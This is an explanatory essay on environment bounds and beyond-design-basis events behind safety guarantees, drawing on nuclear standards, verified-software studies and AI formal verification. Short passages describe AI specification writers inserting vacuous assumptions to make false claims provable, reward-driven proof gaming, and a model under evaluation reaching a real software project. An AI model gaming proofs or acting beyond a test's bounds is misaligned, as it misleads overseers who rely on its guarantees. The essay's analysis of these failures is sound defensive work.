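# Beyond-design-basis events and the environment bounds behind AI safety guarantees

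## What a design basis is and what a guarantee inside it promises

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The wave was higher than the plant's designers had allowed for. It was a beyond-design-basis event, which is an event more severe than the conditions engineers design a system to withstand, or of a kind they left out.

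Engineers design every system for a limited set of conditions and events, called its design basis. A bridge carries loads up to a stated weight, and a sea wall holds back water up to a stated height. Each stated limit on what the surroundings may do is an environment bound. Engineers can then offer a conditional guarantee that the system stays safe if the environment stays within these bounds. An exceedance occurs when the real environment goes outside a bound. Many safety claims about AI systems have the same form, including proofs about how a neural network responds to altered images and claims that a driverless car is safe on permitted roads in permitted weather. Anyone who relies on such a claim needs to know how often the environment will go outside the bounds and what the system is likely to do when that happens.

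### The nuclear terms

Nuclear engineers have worked out this vocabulary in the most detail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards many countries use in their own regulations, defines the design basis in its 2022 glossary as the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account, following established criteria, so that the facility can withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. A plant may well survive events that its designers did not explicitly consider, but those events are not part of its design basis. To "withstand" an event here means to stay within limits that regulators set beforehand, which may allow some release of radioactivity.

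The design basis includes a set of design basis accidents. Designers postulate these accidents, analyse them with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and show that releases stay within acceptable limits. The glossary defines a beyond design basis accident as a postulated accident with more severe conditions than those of design basis accidents.

Designers also consider some accidents beyond the design basis. The IAEA's 2024 safety guide, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, defines these "design extension conditions" as accidents that are worse than design basis accidents or involve additional failures. The rules for them are looser, so analysts may use best-estimate methods (realistic assumptions in place of pessimistic ones) and the equipment may belong to a lower safety class, but releases must still stay within acceptable limits. Examples include a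 station blackout, in which a plant loses both its outside and its emergency supply of alternating current, and a disturbance during which the control rods fail to shut the reactor down.

Whether an event is beyond the design basis depends on the plant's design as well as the event. If the original design included an alternate power source that can carry the essential loads until normal or emergency power returns, a blackout is a design extension condition. At an older plant without such a source, the IAEA counts a blackout as beyond the design basis.

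No reasonable measure could contain the consequences of some accidents once they had begun. A sudden rupture of the reactor vessel is the clearest case, because the vessel holds the core and the water that cools it. For these accidents the IAEA requires "practical elimination", which means designers must show that the sequence of events is physically impossible or, failing that, show with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely. Few accidents can be shown to be physically impossible, because the argument may not rely on active components or operator actions. One exception is the ejection of molten fuel at high pressure in reactors that keep their fuel in many separate pressure tubes, because the hot tubes fail and release the pressure before much of the core melts. The argument that a vessel rupture is extremely unlikely rests on materials, manufacture and lifelong inspection,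 and a low calculated probability is not enough by itself.

In its 2022 glossary, published before the definition was settled, the IAEA warned that the term "practically eliminated" is misleading because readers can take it to mean that practical measures have eliminated the accidents. Analysts actually exclude certain accident sequences from the scenarios they consider. Any guarantee involves such exclusions, and each is a claim about the world that needs its own evidence.

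A cliff edge effect is an abrupt change to a severely abnormal facility state after a small change in some parameter. The IAEA distinguishes it from ordinary worsening because a designer cannot assume that conditions slightly past the bound will cause only slight damage. In its standards, the IAEA therefore calls for a margin between the assumed bound and the point at which the system fails.

Defence in depth, finally, is the practice of placing several levels of protection one behind another, so that each is available if the one before it fails. The IAEA's five levels run from inside the design basis to well outside it:

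| Level | Purpose | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Inside the design basis |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Inside |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Inside, up to the edge |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Beyond |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a significant release of radioactive material | Beyond |

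Countries differ over which level the milder design extension conditions belong to, and some put them at level 3. The arrangement depends on the levels being independent of one another. The IAEA concedes that full independence may be hard to achieve, and lists common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several protections fail, among the things that can undermine it. It also warns designers not to weaken one level just because there are others behind it.

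### What "beyond design basis" does not mean

The nuclear definitions of "beyond design basis" all concern postulated accidents, which somebody has already imagined and described, so the phrase does not mean "unforeseeable". This is even clearer for natural hazards. Wave heights and ground motions vary continuously, and a designer who picks a value knows that larger ones exist.

In *Improving Robustness and Resilience of Nuclear Installations in Response to External Events*, McDuffie and Salmon (2025), safety officers at the IAEA, explain that a very rare event can exceed a plant's design basis without the plant performing badly. The margin in the design should carry the plant through some such events. They use "robustness" for the ability to withstand an external event without damage and "resilience" for the ability to return to a safe state after damage, and they note that ageing, poor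 maintenance and changes in the surroundings can erode both.

People can also prepare for events beyond the design basis. Since the Fukushima accident, the IAEA has asked designers to evaluate natural hazards above the level they designed for. They check whether the structures and equipment needed to reach a safe state could bear the higher loads, and whether staff could restore lost functions with portable pumps and generators once the worst of the event had passed. The time before a function is lost has to exceed the time the crew needs to restore it by some margin. The plans have to allow for damaged roads and for several reactors on one site being in trouble at once.

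Some of this knowledge comes from earlier events elsewhere. After the Blayais plant in France flooded in December 1999, its operators made physical and procedural changes. McDuffie and Salmon think those lessons might have helped the Fort Calhoun plant in the United States, which flooded in June 2011, if it had adopted them in time.

### The form of a conditional guarantee

A little notation makes the logic exact. Let $w$ be a disturbance, meaning everything the surroundings do to the system over some period. Let $W$ be the set of disturbances that stay within the environment bounds, and let $S$ be the safety property. The guarantee is then:

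$$\text{for every } w \in W, \text{ the system under } w \text{ satisfies } S.$$

The guarantee implies nothing about how the system behaves for a $w$ outside $W$, so it remains true whether or not the system fails there. It also remains true if $W$ describes the world poorly, which is how a system with a correct proof can still have an accident.

Enlarging $W$ makes the guarantee stronger and usually harder to establish. A designer who cannot prove $S$ can always make the proof easier by shrinking $W$, even to the empty set, where every property holds trivially. Two systems with the same stated safety property may therefore have guarantees of very different worth.

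Suppose a sea wall is 5 metres high, with a guarantee that the land behind it stays dry for every water level up to 4 metres. $W$ is the range from 0 to 4 metres, $S$ is dry land, and the margin is 1 metre. Water at 4.5 metres is an exceedance without a failure. Water at 5.1 metres spills over the wall. If the pumps that drain the land stand at its lowest point, this is a cliff edge, because the last few centimetres of water also disable the means of recovery.

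Now suppose a ship strikes the wall. The designers described disturbances by water level alone, so no value of $w$ represents this event, and the guarantee depended on the unstated assumption that no ship would come. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes how engineers usually handle this problem. They choose justified worst-case events that bound the space of possibilities, such as the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest object that might hit a reactor building, or they use probability distributions over events. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that judging what is credible is difficult, and that for AI applications it may be hard to list events along enough dimensions to cover what matters.

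They also hold that safety makes sense only for a system together with its environment, because the hazards are in the environment. Their example is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane.

Three kinds of AI guarantee have this form:

- A certified image classifier comes with a proof that its answer for a given image will not change under any alteration of the pixels up to a stated size. $W$ is the set of those small alterations, so a rotated picture may fall outside it, and $S$ is only that the answer stays the same, which does not make the answer correct.
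- An automated vehicle has an operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds and so on) in which its developers designed it to drive. $W$ is that domain and $S$ is safe driving, usually with test results as evidence where the classifier has a proof.
- In guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for verifying AI systems, the proof is relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment behaves and how the system's actions affect it. $W$ contains the environments that behave as the model describes, and $S$ is a formal safety specification.

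### How exceedances enter the probability of failure

In a longer study, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that assurance requires a rationally justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound. A conditional guarantee does not yet supply one for the system in actual use, because actual use includes exceedances. The missing step is short. A year with a failure is either a year without an exceedance or a year with one, and so

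$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{failure inside the bounds}) + P(\text{exceedance}) \times P(\text{failure given exceedance}).$$

Here "failure inside the bounds" means the chance of failure in a year when the environment stays within them. The formula has "at most" because it applies that chance to every year, including those with an exceedance. When exceedances are rare, the difference this makes is negligible.

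Suppose engineers have established that a system fails with a probability of 1 in a million a year as long as its environment stays within the assumed bounds. (Even with a proof, this probability can be above zero, because hardware breaks and some proofs are statistical.) Suppose too that the environment leaves the bounds with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, and that the system fails in half of those cases. The yearly probability of failure is then about 1 in 2,000, some 500 times the probability within the bounds. Over 40 years, there is roughly a 4% chance that the environment leaves the bounds at least once and a 2% chance that the system fails.

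The same arithmetic shows where further work pays off:

| Case | Failure inside the bounds | Exceedance | Failure given exceedance | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Perfect behaviour inside | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Wider bounds | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Gentler failure outside | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 91,000 |

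Making the proof perfect achieves almost nothing in this example. The numbers are invented, and the ranking would be different for a system whose bounds almost never fail. But aviation offers some evidence for the same ranking in well-engineered systems. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the accidents to faults in the requirements, and sometimes further back to the description of the environment or the analysis of hazards. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the safety work had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor. Faulty requirements are a wider category than exceeded bounds, so this evidence does not measure the exceedance term, but it does suggest that checking a system against its stated assumptions is seldom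 the weak point.

Nuclear engineers do a version of the calculation in reverse when they screen a site's hazards. The IAEA glossary defines a "conditional probability value" as an upper bound on the chance that a given type of event, if it occurs, causes unacceptable radiological consequences. Dividing a screening probability level by this value gives the "design basis probability value". In the example above, suppose an engineer wants exceedances to contribute no more than the proved 1 in a million and expects half of them to cause failure. Dividing 1 in a million by one half gives 1 in 500,000, so the bounds would have to be wide enough that the chance of the environment exceeding them is at most 1 in 500,000 a year.

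All of this is only as reliable as its inputs, and two of them are hard to obtain. One is the probability of exceedance. The IAEA accepts that analysts cannot always assign a reliable frequency to a given severity of natural hazard, and in those cases it recommends adding an adequate margin instead of matching severities to frequencies. The problem is worse with an intelligent attacker. Someone who knows that a classifier is certified for small changes can make a large one, and then a yearly frequency taken from ordinary use has little to do with the risk.

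The other quantity is the probability of failure given exceedance. Estimates based on reliability data from normal operation can be far too low, because a single cause is likely to disable several protections at once during an exceedance. If three barriers each fail once in a hundred demands, and their failures are independent, all three would fail together once in a million demands. But if a flood submerges all three, the probability that they fail together is close to 1.

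### Resilience inside and beyond the design basis

Bloomfield and Rushby use "resilience" more broadly than McDuffie and Salmon do, to mean a system's capacity to return to its original state after a shock. They distinguish two types. Type 1 is resilience to design-basis threats and events, which engineers know how to provide through redundancy and fault tolerance, often successfully. Type 2 is resilience to threats and events beyond the design basis, which they consider harder to achieve. These include threats that people knew about but considered incredible or ignored for some other reason, as well as true unknowns, which are the only ones that should be called "unforeseeable".

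Measures for Type 2 can have drawbacks for Type 1. A designer worried about unforeseen events may make a system more varied and interconnected and give it more spare resources, but the authors warn that this might make it more expensive and less than optimal against the events in the design basis. They give no measurements, and the size of these drawbacks surely differs from case to case. Extra connections, for example, can let faults spread. The authors ask that resilience mechanisms break the tight coupling between parts of a system instead of adding to it.

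The IAEA's guide contains an example, although it was not written to illustrate this argument. If a reactor core melts while the coolant is still at high pressure, molten material can burst into the containment building. Plants therefore have systems that release the pressure once a meltdown is unavoidable. If such a system opened by mistake during normal operation, it would itself cause a loss of coolant. The IAEA explains that designers of pressurised water reactors use simple devices that operators open by hand, which removes the risk of an erroneous automatic release and still leaves enough time to act. This design makes the plant depend on people during a severe accident.

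Recovery is also useful only where the loss is tolerable and temporary. It cannot make a leaked secret confidential again, for example. Bloomfield and Rushby do not consider resilience directly applicable where the harm would be irreversible or truly existential, though they see a use for its techniques in early warning.

The inequality can be used to judge such trade-offs. Suppose added equipment cuts the chance of failure in an exceedance from one half to one tenth, but its complexity raises the chance of failure inside the bounds from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 a year. If the yearly probability of an exceedance is 1 in 1,000, the total falls from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 9,000, and the equipment is well worth having. If that probability is 1 in a million, the same equipment makes the system nearly seven times more likely to fail.

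## Writing down what a guarantee assumes

Someone has to write down an environment's bounds before anyone can estimate how often the environment leaves them. When well-engineered systems fail, the fault tends to lie in this step, as in the aircraft accidents that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss.

An engineer can draw up the list by going through the safety argument and asking, at each step, what must be true of the surroundings for that step to hold. This is seldom enough on its own, because people rarely think to write down a condition that has held every day they worked on the system. The engineer then goes through the system's interfaces, where anything enters it, such as sensors, network connections, the power supply and the people who operate it. For each interface, the list should state what may arrive, how much of it, in what order, and who controls it.

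Sorting the items into six kinds helps because each kind needs different evidence. The examples below concern an imaginary hospital delivery robot whose makers guarantee that it will never hit anyone.

| Kind of assumption | What the makers assume | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a disturbance | Nobody steps out less than 1 metre in front of the robot | A child runs out of a doorway |
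| Kind of disturbance | Obstacles reach down to the floor, where the sensor points | Someone leaves a drawer open at chest height |
| Independence of events | The failure of one brake does not make failure of the other more likely | Both brakes draw power from one battery |
| Stability over time | The floor grips the wheels as well as it did in the tests | The cleaners change to a new polish |
| Ability of an attacker | Nobody without the password can send commands | A visitor reads the password off a note |
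| What the system is connected to | Commands come only from the hospital's dispatch computer | A technician connects that computer to the internet |

Measurements can support the assumption about size, but they do little to support the one about an attacker, who can do something nobody has done before. Independence is the easiest assumption to make without noticing, because anyone who multiplies two failure probabilities has already made it. Power plants in Spain and Portugal, for example, did not fail independently in the blackout of April 2025. The assumption about connection, that a test affects nothing outside itself, failed in July 2026, when a model that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating took actions that reached a real software project.

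### Bugs in verified software

Formally verified software is useful for studying missing assumptions because the rest of the argument for its correctness is unusually reliable. Developers write a specification that states what the program must do and what they assume about its surroundings. A computer then checks every step of a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification. If the program still misbehaves, the fault is probably in the specification, the assumptions or the checking tools.

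Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such faults in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several servers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep them consistent, even when a server crashes. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers read the code and documentation, guessed which assumptions might be false, and tested their guesses. They also built a fuzzer, a tool that disturbs a program's environment. Theirs duplicated and reordered network packets, cut off disk writes halfway and returned spurious errors from the operating system.

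They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, although they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the small amount of code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of those could make a server crash or hang. Of the other five bugs, two were in specifications and three were in the verification tools.

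Most of these bugs came from an assumption that a developer could have written in one line. Chapar's algorithms relied on a network that delivers each message exactly once, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one, so a user could see a reply to a message that had disappeared. Verdi's developers assumed that a write to disk either finishes or does not happen. A crash that interrupted a write left an incomplete entry in the server's log, and the server then crashed every time it tried to recover.

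A Verdi server also crashed while trying to bring another server up to date that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because it ran out of memory for nested function calls. The function responsible came from verified code and computed the right answer, but the proof did not cover how much memory it needed.

In IronFleet, the developers had packaged the prover, the program that does the logical work, with incompatible libraries, so it crashed on starting. The crash alone would have been obvious, but the tool that ran the prover had a separate bug and treated the crash as a success. It therefore reported every program as verified, even one that asserted a plain falsehood. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the protocols' clean record to redundancy, because a mistake in the code survives only if a fault in the specification or the verifier hides it. A verifier that accepts everything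 removes that protection for all the code at once.

One of the specification bugs shows how a guarantee can be narrower than its users expect. IronFleet's code discarded duplicate requests, which matters if a client's order to transfer money arrives twice. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known the specification did not cover duplicates, and that discarding them was not part of the property they had set out to prove. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

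Disabling a feature on purpose is also a practical way to find gaps in a list. If the verification still succeeds after someone has broken a feature that users need, the guarantee did not cover that feature. The paper's toolkit combines this technique with a fuzzer and some deliberately failing test cases, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

Three prototypes are a small sample, and the study excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the verifier itself. The concentration of bugs at the interfaces therefore partly reflects where the researchers looked. The absence of protocol bugs is stronger evidence, because the researchers searched hard for them. They also reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. Those systems are larger and have far more users, so the counts are not directly comparable,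 but it does seem that the proofs prevented protocol bugs and that the remaining risk lay in the assumptions.

### A gap between two proofs: Wi-Fi encryption

In 2017 the security researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. Other researchers had proved years earlier that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part.

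After the handshake, the device encrypts each packet using the key and a packet number. The encryption is secure only if the device never uses the same number twice with the same key. If the access point does not receive the fourth message of the handshake, it resends the third. Many devices responded to the repeated message by reinstalling the same key and resetting the packet number. An attacker who blocked the fourth message could therefore make numbers repeat and, in some cases, decrypt traffic.

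The theorem about the handshake remained true, since the attacker never learned the key. The proof covered how the two sides agree on a key but left out the step where a device installs it. The encryption depended on each device installing a key only once, which the proof did not guarantee. Device makers fixed the problem with software updates that stop a device from reinstalling a key already in use.

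These gaps are hard to find by reviewing either proof alone, because each is correct. When engineers combine two guarantees, they have to write down what each one requires from the other and check that the other provides it.

### What a published list looks like

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to memory and hardware), publish the assumptions behind their proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes the following:

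- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions. The kernel therefore inherits whatever environment bounds the chip has, such as its temperature range.
- No device that can write to memory without going through the processor is present, or else such devices behave properly. A faulty one could overwrite the kernel, so the developers of its driver have to verify the driver too.
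- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information could escape.

The developers write about the last item, "We know this not to be the case." A program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes, and the model does not include timing. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. Someone who saw only the headline result, that secrets do not leak, would not know about this limit.

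The developers are just as frank on the page about virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs from one another. They worked out by hand which conditions the kernel must meet for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs, and they proved that it meets them. But no machine has checked that the set of conditions is complete, and they say readers have to trust them on this.

The list lets a reviewer examine a few small, specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code, so the developers do not regard it as an admission of weakness. They advise anyone who doubts the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, because these are much more likely to cause problems. Even with a perfect list, the guarantee would still depend on some physical assumptions, since a cosmic ray can change a bit in memory.

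The entry on devices that write directly to memory is a good model for entries in other lists, because it states the assumption, the harm if the assumption is false, and who has to keep it true. If an entry states only the assumption, readers can easily agree with it and then forget it.

Proof-checking software can produce part of the list automatically by reporting a proof's axioms, which are statements the checker accepts without proof. An axiom that contradicts the rest of the theory makes every statement provable, including false ones. The Ethereum Foundation's documentation for a set of proofs about SP1, a virtual machine, names the four axioms they depend on, so a sceptical reader can examine those directly. One of them states that a channel between a simulated machine and its host computer is switched off. But a list of axioms does not show what the definitions leave out. The Wi-Fi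 proof needed no axiom about installing a key only once, because its model did not include key installation.

### Reading the scope of a current proof

The same reading applies to much newer results. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, while such work used to take experts years.

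According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that developers had already written to feed the libraries random inputs. Claude proved that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. Where ordinary testing tries a large sample of inputs, this covers all of them up to the limit. Each phrase in the statement also marks a boundary:

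| What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger files |
| The 239 test programs | Library functions that these programs never call |
| A single thread of execution | Applications that use the library from several threads at once |
| Code compiled for RISC-V processors | The same library compiled for another type of processor |
| A model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory | Differences between the model and a real machine |
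| No crash, memory error or failed check | Wrong output from a program that exits normally |

A user who wants to rely on such a proof has to compare this table with how they use the library. A phone app that opens small pictures one at a time will probably stay under the size limit, but it runs on a different processor. A server that decompresses large archives on many threads falls outside several of the bounds. The version also matters, because Claude found and patched bugs in some of the libraries during the work, and a proof about the patched code does not cover the old release.

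Some of these limits may not last long. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than those of RISC-V. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers, from start to finish, a Linux program compiled for x86. Because the proof concerns the compiled file, nobody has to assume that the compiler is free of bugs. Such work removes an assumption rather than making the proof of the existing statement more certain.

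### When an AI system writes the specification

As proofs become easier to produce, the assumptions become a larger part of the remaining work. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that an AI system may now write the model of the program, the specification and the proof without a person reviewing the first two. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and so has an interest in this warning, but their examples come from published benchmarks.

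In one of them, researchers asked AI translators to put a deliberately false mathematical claim into formal language: if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. (The right answer is 45.) One translator added the condition that $x$ is a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the premise can never be true, and the false claim becomes provable. This is a guarantee with an empty $W$. A quick test for this problem is to ask for at least one realistic case that meets all the assumptions together.

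Another benchmark tested whether AI models could describe real software. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the protocol in etcd, a widely used data store, it essentially reproduced the textbook version from the protocol's original research paper. This formal model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI models, the specifications were almost always grammatically correct but matched the code only about 46% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus recommend using fixed rules to translate code into a formal model where possible. A weaker check is to run the program and the formal model on the same inputs and compare the results.

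These figures will probably improve as models do. The incentive behind the failures may be harder to remove, because a system that developers reward for completing proofs can earn that reward by adding assumptions. A reviewer should therefore read the assumptions before the proof and be suspicious of any added late in the work.

### Deriving assumptions from the safety property

The engineer can also start from the safety property and the system's design, rather than from a finished argument, and work out what the environment must do for the property to hold. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) propose this method in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* and call it introspective environment modelling. Ideally it gives the weakest sufficient assumption, the one that rules out the fewest environments. In the notation of $W$ and $S$, this is the largest $W$ for which the guarantee is true.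 The system must also be able to check the assumption while it runs.

Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, works through an example in which an automated car travels at 20 metres per second in an empty lane. A slow queue of five cars, A to E, occupies the lane to its right, and any of them might pull out. The automated car has a laser sensor with a 300-metre range and can brake to a stop within 40 metres.

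The safety property is that the distance to every object always stays above zero. The car cannot check this because it lacks information about every object and about the distant future. Seshia therefore substitutes a property the car can check, which is that the distance to every object the sensors detect stays above zero for the time the car needs to stop. This is justified only if the sensors detect everything that could matter in that time. Seshia assumes that they do, but a pedestrian hidden behind the queue would make the assumption false.

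Cars C, D and E are more than 40 metres ahead, so the automated car can stop before reaching them and needs no assumption about them. Cars A and B are closer. The lanes are 3 metres wide and the cars at most 2 metres wide, which leaves a gap of 1 metre between two cars in the middle of neighbouring lanes. If a car must not close this gap within $t$ seconds, its sideways speed has to stay below

$$v = \frac{1\ \text{metre}}{t}.$$

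Seshia concludes that A must move sideways at less than 1 metre per second and B at less than 0.5. These limits fit the formula if A has to stay out of the way for one second and B for two. The car can check both limits by estimating the speeds from its sensor readings. It repeats the check every few milliseconds because the assumptions can stop holding at any moment. If the check fails, the car switches to a more cautious mode with a weaker guarantee.

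Seshia's example mistakenly gives the stopping time as 2 seconds, but a car covers 40 metres in 2 seconds only if it does not slow down. Under steady braking from 20 metres per second, it averages 10 metres per second and needs 4 seconds. If car B has to stay out of the lane until the automated car has stopped, the limit on B's sideways speed is therefore 0.25 metres per second instead of 0.5. Suppose B drifts across at 0.4 metres per second and the automated car brakes from the moment the drift begins. B enters its path after 2.5 seconds, while the automated car is still moving at 7.5 metres per second. A monitor set to the published limit would not have raised an alarm. The method still works with the corrected limit, but a derived assumption clearly needs as much checking as a proof.

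Doing this by hand is tedious even for five cars, so Seshia also describes an algorithm. In its test case, car A has to keep car B in view on a road divided into numbered squares, while car C may cut in between them. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It checks whether any controller for car A can succeed whatever B and C do. Here none can, because C can block the view.
2. It builds a graph of all the ways in which the other cars can force a failure. Each node is a situation and each arrow is a possible move.
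3. It looks for the cheapest set of arrows whose removal cuts every path from the start to a failure. It considers only arrows at least a chosen number of steps before the failure, so that there is time to react.
4. It turns each removed arrow into an assumption of the form "in this situation, the other cars will not make this move".

With a warning time of one step, the algorithm produces three assumptions, each forbidding one combined move by B and C from the same starting situation. A monitor can check them by comparing just two consecutive moments. When an assumption fails, the car hands control to its human driver. Whether one step is enough warning depends on how long a step lasts.

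The method does not yet scale well. The graph becomes too large for complicated situations, real roads are not made of squares, and the example uses a very simple sensor model. A more basic obstacle is that some settings have no single weakest assumption, and in others finding one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for all large cases (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008, *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*).

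When a system contains a neural network, engineers can apply the idea to the conventional parts alone. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows how to compute the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system stays safe. Proving that the network meets this assumption is infeasible because it would require a model of the camera, the weather and everything in view. Engineers can still use the assumption to train and test the network, and to monitor its outputs during operation.

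When a system cannot monitor the weakest assumption, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry accept a stronger one that it can monitor. For instance, a car's braking distance depends on tyre grip, which is hard to measure before braking. Its designers could instead assume that the road is dry and the temperature well above freezing, which the car can check more easily. This assumption excludes many wet roads on which the car would have been safe, so the car will hand over control more often than necessary. The guarantee also depends on the road having good grip in these conditions, which would not be true on a patch of oil, so that assumption should be listed too.

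## Choosing how large a disturbance to assume: storms and floods

Engineers choose the level in an assumption such as "the water will stay below this level" in one of two ways. They can decide how small the yearly chance of the water exceeding it should be, then use statistics to estimate the matching level. Or they can use physics and judgement to estimate the worst credible case, and design for that. In the United States, flood insurance maps show the area that a flood with a 1% yearly chance would cover, whereas designers of the most hazardous dams have used the heaviest rainfall that experts consider possible.

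A bound taken from statistics comes with an estimate, possibly a poor one, of the probability that it will be exceeded. People easily assume that this probability is zero for a worst case, because a worst case is usually stated without one.

### What a return period means

The return period of a flood is the inverse of its yearly probability. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring each year, even if one occurred last year. If the yearly probability is $p$ and the years are independent, then

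$$P(\text{at least one exceedance in } n \text{ years}) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Someone who lives beside a river for 30 years therefore has about a one in four chance of seeing a 100-year flood. The same formula covers several sites or several bounds, with $n$ counting all the independent chances:

| Bound | Exposure | Chance of at least one exceedance |
|---|---|---|
| 100-year flood | One site for 30 years | 26% |
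| 1,000-year flood | One site for 40 years | 4% |
| 1,000-year flood | 50 independent sites for 40 years | 86% |
| Twenty independent bounds, each exceeded once in 1,000 years | One system for one year | 2% |

The owner of one site is unlikely to see a 1,000-year flood in 40 years, but a regulator responsible for 50 sites should expect about two. This expected number is the same whether or not the sites flood independently. If all 50 lie on the same coast, one storm may flood many of them together, which makes 40 years without a flood more likely but makes a year with a flood much worse.

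The row with twenty bounds shows the risk of relying on a long list of assumptions. A guarantee that needs all twenty bounds to hold stops applying when any one of them fails. Each bound seems safe by itself, but the chance that at least one fails over 40 years is 55%.

The formula also shows how little can be concluded from a record with no floods above a given level. Suppose the water has not passed that level in 100 years. If the yearly probability of passing it were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of 100 years without such a flood. At 95% confidence, the record therefore shows only that the probability is below about 3% a year. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of years without such a flood, so it would take about 3,000 of those years to show that the yearly probability is below 1 in 1,000.

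### Extrapolating from a short record

Statisticians can learn more from a record by using how high the water rose each time, rather than only whether it passed the level. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails, has two methods for doing this.

In the block maxima method, they divide the record into blocks, usually years, and keep the largest value from each. Under broad conditions, the maxima of large blocks follow one family of curves, much as averages follow the bell curve. The method wastes data, because a year with two great storms contributes only one value. In the peaks-over-threshold method, they keep every separate peak above some high threshold $u$. The amount $y$ by which a peak passes the threshold then approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

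$$P(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale, and the shape parameter $\xi$ determines how quickly extreme values become rare. If $\xi$ is negative, the values have an upper limit. If it is zero, each extra metre divides the probability by the same factor. If it is positive, the tail is heavy and much larger events remain possible.

Suppose a tide gauge has run for 50 years and recorded two peaks a year above 3 metres, or 100 in all. A statistician estimates a scale of 0.25 metres and a shape of zero. The standard error of the shape is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. With the scale held fixed, the estimated flood levels are:

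| Shape | 100-year level | 10,000-year level |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.8 m | 4.1 m |
| 0 | 4.3 m | 5.5 m |
| 0.2 | 5.4 m | 10.8 m |

With a shape of −0.2, the sea can never rise above 4.25 metres at this site, while with a shape of 0.2, the 10,000-year flood is nearly 11 metres high. Fifty years of readings cannot rule out either shape. In a real analysis, the scale estimate would change along with the shape, which would narrow the range somewhat. All of these figures assume that the climate and coastline stay as they were during the record.

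An experiment on language models shows that a shape estimate can be wrong even when the fit passes a standard test. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored the toxicity of a model's replies to 2,000 prompts and fitted the distribution to the worst 5%, or 100 replies. The estimated shape was 0.69 for the ordinary model and 0.97 after Zhou added noise to its inputs, and both fits passed the test. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, so almost all of the apparent difference had come from the small sample.

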